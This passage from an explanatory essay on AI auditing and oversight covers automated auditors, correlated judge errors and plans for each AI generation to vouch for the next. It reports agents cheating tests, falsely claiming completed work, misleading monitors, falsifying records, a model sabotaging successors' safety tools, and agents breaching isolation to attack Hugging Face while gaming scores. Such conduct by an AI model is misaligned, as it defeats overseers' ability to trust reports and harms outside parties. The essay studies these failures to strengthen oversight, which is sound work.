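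The investigator easily found behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but did much worse with behaviours that depend on circumstances. One model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator that never mentioned Anthropic found nothing unusual. One tool exposed this behaviour by having the model write messages that a user might send. Some began by introducing the user as an Anthropic researcher, and when the investigator sent these back to the model, it responded with the glowing feedback.

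Interpretability tools gave mixed results. In one group of models, a tool that describes internal activations in words raised the detection rate for hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. On average, though, tools that generated varied prompts helped more than interpretability tools did.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator could fail to reach the right conclusion even when a tool produced the right evidence. It often used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Sometimes it followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. Together with the summary that left out two saboteurs, this suggests that AI auditors fail at weighing evidence as well as at finding it. A developer that reads only an auditor's conclusions will therefore miss some faults that are plainly visible in the auditor's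 transcripts.

### What planted faults can show about natural ones

Failures in these tests are easier to interpret than successes. If an auditor misses a behaviour that a model displays and makes no special effort to hide, people have good reason to distrust the auditor when it reports no faults in other models. People learn less if the auditor finds the behaviour, because a fault that arises during ordinary training may be harder to find than one planted deliberately.

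In *AuditBench*, the auditor found the same planted behaviours much more easily in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from conversations. Training the models not to confess also changed how hard the behaviours were to find. A catch rate therefore depends on how researchers planted the fault as well as on the auditor's skill, and nobody knows which method best matches how faults arise naturally.

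The planted faults also leave out what people fear most, a model that deliberately hides its misbehaviour. The saboteurs in Anthropic's test were not trained to hide their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues left to later work the case of a model that recognises the audit and behaves well until it ends. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

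There is some evidence that skill at finding planted faults carries over to natural ones. Anthropic's agents found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, including what the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But researchers can calculate a catch rate only for planted faults, because they can't count natural faults they don't know about. That rate is best treated as a rough upper limit for natural faults. If an auditor finds half the planted faults, that gives no reason to expect it to find more than half of the natural ones.

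If an auditor catches only 50% of serious faults, a clean report is fairly weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and the auditor catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that a model has a serious fault falls from 10% to about 5%. A developer could add a second auditor, but the benefit depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first.

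### The arithmetic of a second auditor

Correlated errors are mistakes that two overseers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose each of two auditors misses a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². At the other extreme, if they always miss the same faults, both miss with probability *p*. The correlation *r* measures how far the pair has moved from independence, where *r* is 0, to complete overlap, where *r* is 1. The distance between the two extremes is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*), which gives:

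Probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

If two auditors each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.02% |
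| 1 | 10% | 2% |

Better auditors can still miss the same faults. If two auditors each miss only 2% of faults, but their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second misses just over half of the faults the first missed. A developer that assumed their misses were independent would expect the pair to miss one fault in 2,500, but the pair would miss about one in 100.

Repeated runs of the same auditor probably tend to miss the same faults too. If five runs each had an independent 13% chance of finding the hidden aim in Anthropic's game, at least one would find it about half the time. Anthropic pooled many runs and found it only 42% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the pooling, since the right finding had to stand out from the wrong ones. The rest is consistent with copies of one agent tending to get stuck in the same place.

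### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, because they have official answers and hundreds of models have taken the same tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with more options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

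These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas *r* describes how often both fail on the same case, so the percentages cannot be used as *r* in the formula above. They matter for oversight because a judge without an official answer will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark one another's answers, every judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. The judges also underrated stronger models, since they could not recognise a correct answer they did not know.

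Researchers had already found that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. Many therefore use a different model as the judge, but a judge may also favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity had to adjust for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

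Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the official answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

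Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this across 130 models even though they compared each one only with models from other developers. They did not establish the cause. If the trend continues, a second AI judge will add less as models improve and developers rely more on AI judges.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested answered the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. A few of the official answers may be wrong, but a panel of those 37 models would not have helped with the rest.

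The overlap still appears in newer work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority sometimes outvoted it.

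That last figure suggests that a better way to combine auditors is for developers to follow up every checkable finding, however few auditors report it. When models disagree on a legal question, there is no sign of which dissenting model is right, but an auditor that finds a fault can often supply a case that staff can reproduce. If staff reproduce a fault that only one auditor in five reported, it doesn't matter that the other four missed it. This approach produces more false alarms, since each additional auditor adds its own.

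All of these studies concern knowledge and reasoning, and most used models that have since been replaced. None measured how often two auditors miss the same deception or sabotage. The studies give good reason to doubt that auditors' errors are independent, but they do not provide the correlation a developer would need to calculate how much a second auditor would improve detection.

### When the audited agent explains itself

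Auditors can also make the same mistake because they heard the same misleading account. The self-published essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal experiment on how one auditor responds to such an account, using 150 invented cases about purchasing, system access and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI agent had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the rules. An AI auditor gave a first verdict in private, and in most cases the agent then replied before the auditor's final verdict.

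In about one case in eight, the auditor first objected and then accepted the decision, although the agent had offered no new evidence. Typically the agent admitted the gap and argued that disclosure or later testing would address it, and the auditor then turned its objection into a caveat. When the agent could not reply, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced how often it was persuaded from 12% to 4%.

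This was a small test, and the comparison with 25 cases is weaker than it looks. An auditor that wrongly accepted 12% of such cases in the long run would still accept none in about 4% of batches of 25. The experiment does show a weakness that a quiz cannot reveal, because the auditor had recognised the problem before it dropped its objection. A second auditor that hears the same explanation may do the same, so a developer that wants two separate opinions should let at least one auditor decide without hearing the agent. The essay also proposes that an auditor should withdraw an objection only if it receives new evidence or states why the objection no longer applies. The essay acknowledges that new evidence is hard to define, since a fresh analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind.

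### Developers' models that help to assess themselves

Developers already use their own models to assess their own models. Treutlein and colleagues write that existing Claude models help Anthropic to monitor AI agents on its systems, write research code and assess the alignment of new Claude models. In their own experiment, they trained the saboteurs from an internal version of Claude, then used that same version as the judge to confirm that the saboteurs had learned to sabotage. It was also one of the two harmless models in the audit.

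Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings for its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, discusses the use of the model in its own evaluation. The studies of AI judges give reason to expect errors in the model's favour, though neither practice shows that the results are wrong. Readers cannot estimate the size of any such errors without comparison ratings from people or an unrelated model.

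The concern grows when a model helps to build the tools that will later check its successors. It appears in an outside review of the safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. To scheme on that scale, the model would need both expert stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it fell short.

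Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it, with little contact with the company. They warn of a "circular dependence" if AI systems help to write the monitors, tests and logging systems that later oversee AI. A misaligned model can then weaken oversight. In their scenario, the model leaves small defects in the safety tools it works on, code reviewers who trust its work approve the tools, and a more capable successor passes tests that would otherwise have caught it.

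The reviewers reasoned that this scenario could happen but did not observe it. They rate its plausibility as low to moderate, but rising as models write more safety-critical code. They find a more ordinary version highly plausible wherever oversight is weak. In that version, the model has no bad aims, but staff hand it so much work that they no longer understand their own safety systems. In both versions, two tools that look like separate safeguards may share a defect because the same model wrote them.

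### Making the checks less alike

The usual response is to use another developer's model as the auditor. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's leading public models, partly because developers who test alone can develop blind spots. Another developer's model is also less likely to share a hidden aim that arose from one company's training.

Using an auditor from a different company probably helps less with ordinary errors. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other traits, two models that both got a question wrong were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but only by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on the other. Most of the agreement occurred regardless of which companies made the models. A developer should therefore choose a second auditor based on how differently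 it performs from the first on the same tests, and treat a different brand as only a weak sign of independence.

Adding a different kind of evidence can help more than adding more of the same kind. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind's safety case for relying almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour, and note that engineers in other industries also use formal analysis, operating experience and scrutiny of how an organisation built the system. Running more tests may add little by itself. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them measured whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Combining different kinds of evidence into an overall judgement of how likely a model is to be safe is a separate problem.

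Human spot checks exposed two saboteurs that the automated summary had missed. But the checks were not fully independent, because the researcher used the automated auditor's scores to choose which transcripts to read. If the auditor had scored a fault low, the researcher and the auditor would probably both have missed it. People can avoid this by reading some transcripts at random, although they may still share some of the models' weaknesses. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image-recognition systems trained on more data made mistakes that were more like people's.

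Developers can measure how much their checks overlap by giving two auditors, human or AI, the same planted faults and counting those that both miss. If each auditor misses 10 out of 100 and their misses are independent, they should have about one miss in common. Five or six in common would mean a correlation of about 0.5, though the correlation may differ for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

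## Whether each generation of AI can vouch for the next

Developers who cannot judge a very capable AI system directly might still be able to start by judging a weaker one. In the usual version of this plan, people verify a first model, that model helps them assess a slightly stronger one, and the stronger one helps assess its own successor. Because people check the first model themselves, the plan avoids an endless regress of judges, but every later assessment must also be sound.

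### What has to hold at each hand-over

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), describes the plan in detail. It calls the first model Agent 0 and assumes that people have established that this model is not scheming. At each later stage, many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1. Their work ends in a *safety assessment*, which combines many pieces of evidence into an overall judgement of how likely the model is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, and it helps to assess Agent N+2. People hand over a larger share of the research each time. The hope is that if each jump in capability is small, the existing agents can do the research that the next jump requires.

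A hand-over is sound only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Agent N is not scheming. If it is, it can sabotage the research on its successor.
2. Agent N and the people working with it are able to find a way to align Agent N+1.
3. The safety assessment is no more confident than the evidence justifies.
4. People will be able to judge the research that Agent N+1 produces, because the next assessment depends on it.
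5. The developer holds the model back if the assessment is bad.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Claude already led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worried that a model might weaken the tests its successor has to pass. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add that it might influence the successor's training. They call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each misaligned generation is more capable than the last.

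### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each hand-over is sound with probability 0.95. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the probability that ten hand-overs are all sound is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. It drops below one half at the fourteenth hand-over. For a 95% chance that all ten are sound, each would need to be sound with a probability of about 0.995.

Repair changes this a great deal. Let *p* be the probability that a hand-over is sound at the first attempt, and *d* the probability that people catch and repair a failure before they rely on the new model. An unsound model then gets through only if the hand-over fails and people miss the failure, so:

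Probability that *n* hand-overs are all sound = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]ⁿ

| Share of failures caught and repaired in time | Ten hand-overs all sound | Twenty hand-overs all sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 78% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Repairing failures late also helps. Suppose people catch half of all failures in time, get another 50% chance at each later hand-over to find one they missed, and can then go back to the last sound model. After ten hand-overs, the model in use is sound with a probability of about 0.95. The probability that no unsound model was ever in use is still only 0.78, so the higher figure is reassuring only if an unsound model does no irreparable harm before it is replaced and does not obstruct the search for its own faults.

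If the same blind spot threatens all ten hand-overs, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that all are sound is higher than the 0.60 expected if they were independent. If their failures overlapped completely, it would be 0.95. But a shared blind spot also makes repair unlikely, because later checks miss what earlier ones missed.

Setting the checks in advance can stop them from deteriorating along with the models. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves a model's safety and requires every update to pass the same test. A model that has gone wrong cannot loosen the test if it has no access to it, but the test still covers only what its designers thought to measure.

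### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Nobody knows the true probability that a hand-over is sound. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured something related to it, which is how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one that resists. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight:

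- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

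Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

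These estimates already allow for intermediate models. Splitting one large jump into several small ones gives each Guard an opponent closer to its own level, but every Guard has to win, so the probabilities multiply. Whether splitting helps depends mainly on how much advantage a Guard has over an equally capable Houdini. Suppose that one point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, as in the simplest form of the model, and that the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard. If Guards have an advantage of 600 points, a single jump succeeds 24% of the time, while four jumps of 200 points all succeed 68% of the time. If they have no advantage, a single jump succeeds 1% of the time, and four smaller jumps all succeed even less often. Small steps therefore make the plan workable only where overseeing is a good deal easier than evading oversight.

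Backdoor Code was the most worrying game in this respect, because Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. The more capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but they were no better at getting one past the Guard.

The 10% figure is not a reliable estimate of the plan's chance of success, because Engels and colleagues instructed every Houdini to resist, whereas a new model may not be scheming at all. They also tested only single steps and calculated the rest, and they acknowledge that in a real chain, errors at one step could reduce or worsen errors at the next. The ranking of the games is probably more informative than the percentages, because it shows how much the outcome depends on what the overseer has to do.

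### How the plan can fail without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain can break even if no model in it is scheming. They worry that well-meaning agents and people could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next model, because people would then know they had failed.

Their argument distinguishes tasks that have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, from those that do not, which they call fuzzy. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers does not help much with these, since reviewers tend to be wrong in the same direction.

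Alignment research is full of such tasks because researchers cannot run the decisive experiment of putting a powerful model where it could cause a catastrophe and seeing whether it does. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests, internal activations and weaker models with planted faults, and somebody has to judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. Even an agent running seemingly routine tests for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Later, agents would also invent the measures and assemble the safety assessments, and people would read the results as a funding body reads the results of a grant.

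Human scientists make systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They eventually corrected the mistake because they could keep testing the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI developer may not get that chance, since an overconfident assessment can lead it to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

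They also give several reasons why people may find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers do not notice.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.
- Aligning a very capable system may require arguments that people cannot follow at all.
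- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between results become harder to trace.
- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their mistakes overlap more than those of different people.

Current models already show some bad research habits. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks get harder. They have not measured how many errors survive review, and say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than human research.

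### Evidence that is right but wrongly combined

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each providing some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But all ten may rely on the same assumption about how such models behave. If that assumption is false, they all lose their value as evidence.

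The mistake can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone reads the papers, that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten such results, if they are independent, reduce the chance to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the results would look just as reassuring for a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. Even a careful eleventh paper would hardly change it if it relied on the same assumption.

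The same problem limits the value of a second auditor, but here it is harder to measure. Researchers can test two auditors on the same planted faults, but they have no past safety assessments of superhuman models with known outcomes. Some overlaps are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but a group of papers may also overlap even though no two of them appear related. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the task manageable, but people would then have to trust its choice.

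The usual remedies do not solve this either. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can mark, but to confirm that the skill carries over, they would need to be able to mark the real task. They could also use scalable oversight to divide the assessment into smaller questions, but some of those would still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is. Someone would also have to combine the answers, and existing methods such as debate were designed for chains of deduction rather than overlapping probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues present these as open problems and do not claim that they are insoluble.

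### Carlsmith's case for trying

Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he too thinks the plan could easily fail. He argues that building an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who thinks people can build an aligned superintelligence unaided should therefore think they can build the AI researcher too, and it would then help them do the remaining work much faster. He also thinks people may need that help, because safety research may come too late if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still moves at human speed.

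His distinction between judging an output and judging the process behind it is especially useful for a chain of hand-overs. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden. That review may be enough if the manager has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything. Similarly, the stronger the evidence that Agent N is not scheming, the less thoroughly people need to check its research on Agent N+1.

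People can collect some of that evidence by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose they can mark physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train the model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on level 3. Carlsmith acknowledges that this does not work on a scheming model that manipulates the evidence. People therefore have to rule out scheming before they can get good evidence about the process, which makes Agent 0 and the first few hand-overs especially important.

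He also proposes that developers first automate empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, and then use a great deal of it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. They could also ask models to forecast events that have already happened but are missing from their training data.

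Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments very similar to Carlsmith's, so the two sides disagree more about how much the experiments can achieve than about what to do next. Carlsmith hopes that most of the work will be experimental, but he too says that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. His experiments would show whether a checking method works on questions with known answers, but not whether it works equally well on a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues distrust the inference from the first to the second.

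A further, practical objection comes from a commenter on the LessWrong essay *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, who argues that automation may not speed up progress much because it takes so much skilled labour to tell good alignment research from research that merely looks good. The commenter guesses that progress would be no more than three times faster, and possibly slower if mistakes get through. This is one person's intuition, but the plan's supporters do have to account for the time needed for checking, since research that AI produces in a day is of little use for the next hand-over if people need a year to check it.

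### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence that AI can already do part of this work comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. It resembles a single link in the chain, since a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one. Results were scored by how much of the performance gap between the two models the training recovered, where 0 means that the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means that it reaches its full ability. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours summed across the agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains did not carry over to a production model.

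*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the larger study from August 2026, which used the automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8. The study targeted ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model, and had to write up each training method before seeing its results. A method's score combined three to five benchmarks, and was zero if even one of them did not improve. Other copies of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking, such as the use of test data.

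The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

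A smaller experiment in the same study comes closest to the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. This shows that a model can help to correct known faults in a slightly stronger one. However, Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same automated audit that was used for the final measurement, so the result is weaker evidence about other situations than the tests on unseen benchmarks are.

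In all these experiments, people decided beforehand what counted as success. They chose the ten failures and inspected samples from each benchmark before accepting it. The agents searched for remedies, and the benchmarks measured how well the remedies worked. At a real hand-over, someone must also decide whether those measurements are enough to show that the model is safe. The agents made no such decision. The result therefore supports Carlsmith's optimism about empirical research but hardly bears on the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

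Agents also need a measurable target, and Chen and colleagues point out that they have none if a failure is new, or so rare in weaker models that nobody built a benchmark for it. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment slow. The study did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. An appendix to the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the models became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the study's check for lost ability, which had too few test questions to reliably detect drops this small.

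The agents sometimes cheated as well. A monitor built on Claude flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and a further review confirmed them. In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. The 2.4% covers only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

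The second version replaced "Reliably" in the title with "Well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately. Anthropic had already concluded from the April experiment that the main difficulty was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If agents take over designing evaluations too, a flaw in one evaluation will affect all the research that relies on it.

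### Keeping people in the chain

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automating alignment research is almost a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, and everything afterwards would depend on whether they had got that system right. This objection holds against a plan in which people permanently stop taking part in the research, but Carlsmith's plan does not require that. He suggests people could let automated research run ahead, evaluate it as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem.

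Human involvement helps only if people have a real chance of catching a failure. If the person who approves Agent N+1 reads only a summary by Agent N, the approval adds little protection against Agent N's mistakes. It adds more if staff rerun some of the decisive experiments themselves, or use tests that no earlier model wrote or saw.

Developers could try to measure that chance. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short post about an earlier paper, proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI research without telling them, to see whether they notice. The author now thinks the experiment mostly does not work as designed, but something similar might. A working version would give a rough estimate of *d*, the share of failures that people catch before the next hand-over, at least for flaws like the planted ones. Without such an estimate, a developer that plans ten hand-overs and correctly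 judges each to be 95% safe cannot tell whether its chance of getting through them all is closer to 60% or to 95%.

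## How much AI activity people are able to check

People can catch a failure only in activity they can check, and *delay*, *volume* and *difficulty* limit how much they can check. Delay means the harm happens before anyone looks. Volume means there is more to read than people have time for. Difficulty means people read the work and still can't tell whether it is sound. Extra reviewers help with volume but not with difficulty, and even an excellent reviewer can't prevent a deletion that happened before the review.

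### A measure for each limit

Delay matters because an agent keeps working while people find out what it is doing:

Actions taken before intervention = actions per minute × minutes needed to detect, decide and stop

An agent that acts once every five seconds takes 12 actions a minute. If people need thirty minutes to step in, it has taken 360 actions by then.

Pistillo and colleagues split the delay into the time a monitor takes to flag an action, the time before a person starts reviewing the flag, and the time from then until a remedy. They cite an incident from September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the agent acted every five seconds, it would have taken up to 216 actions before the review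 began and about 1,800 afterwards, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

When cases arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows by the difference. A team that receives 105 cases a week and reviews 100 will have a backlog of 260 after a year. Sudden surges are worse. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, the last flag would wait 100 weeks. They say reviewers would probably speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not by enough.

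A team can shorten its review queue by reading less carefully or by sending fewer cases to people, so a short queue does not prove that people are keeping up. Anyone who measures the backlog also has to measure what share of the AI's work people read and how closely they read it.

To measure difficulty, researchers can again plant faults, but give the reviewer unlimited time. The share of faults the reviewer still misses measures difficulty, while faults missed only when the reviewer is hurried are due to volume. The two limits interact, since a reviewer who needs forty minutes instead of ten to understand a change can check only a quarter as many. Developers already see signs of the difficulty limit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, warns that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

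### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products, and ran as tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some reposted press reports say 12,000 agents exchanged messages, which is ten times too high.

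The correct figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. They found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked.

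The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The three investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI. If each had read one message or file a minute for eight hours on each of those days, together they would have finished about 8,600, roughly an eighth of the total, and none of the longer records. Instead, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, and spent roughly $400,000 in free AI model credits.

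The investigators also faced obstacles that faster reading would not have removed. Agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7% of the longer records the investigators evaluated, although all the observed falsification was small in scale. The investigators were sometimes unsure what a piece of an agent's reasoning meant. They thought one recurring term referred to a phase of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The activity was hard to interpret even for these specialists, who had access to the reasoning and could ask OpenAI's staff questions.

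OpenAI had several warnings but was slow to grasp what was happening. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first used an improvised message board on 12 May, during training. In late May, an internal team saw agents using such a board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the alert to agents using the board and decided the evaluation could continue.

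By 4 July, the agents were so active that an internal service failed. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which accidentally erased the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it made the connection a day later, after asking Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in its investigation and learning that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

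OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover the attack and ten weeks to understand the behaviour that led to it. One team had seen the behaviour in May and an alarm had gone off in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. Most of the delay came between the first sighting and the decision to act on it. The company's own records also contained evidence that unauthorised communication had become more frequent over the course of a training run, which OpenAI found when it later reviewed them with newer monitors.

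### How laboratories check their own agents

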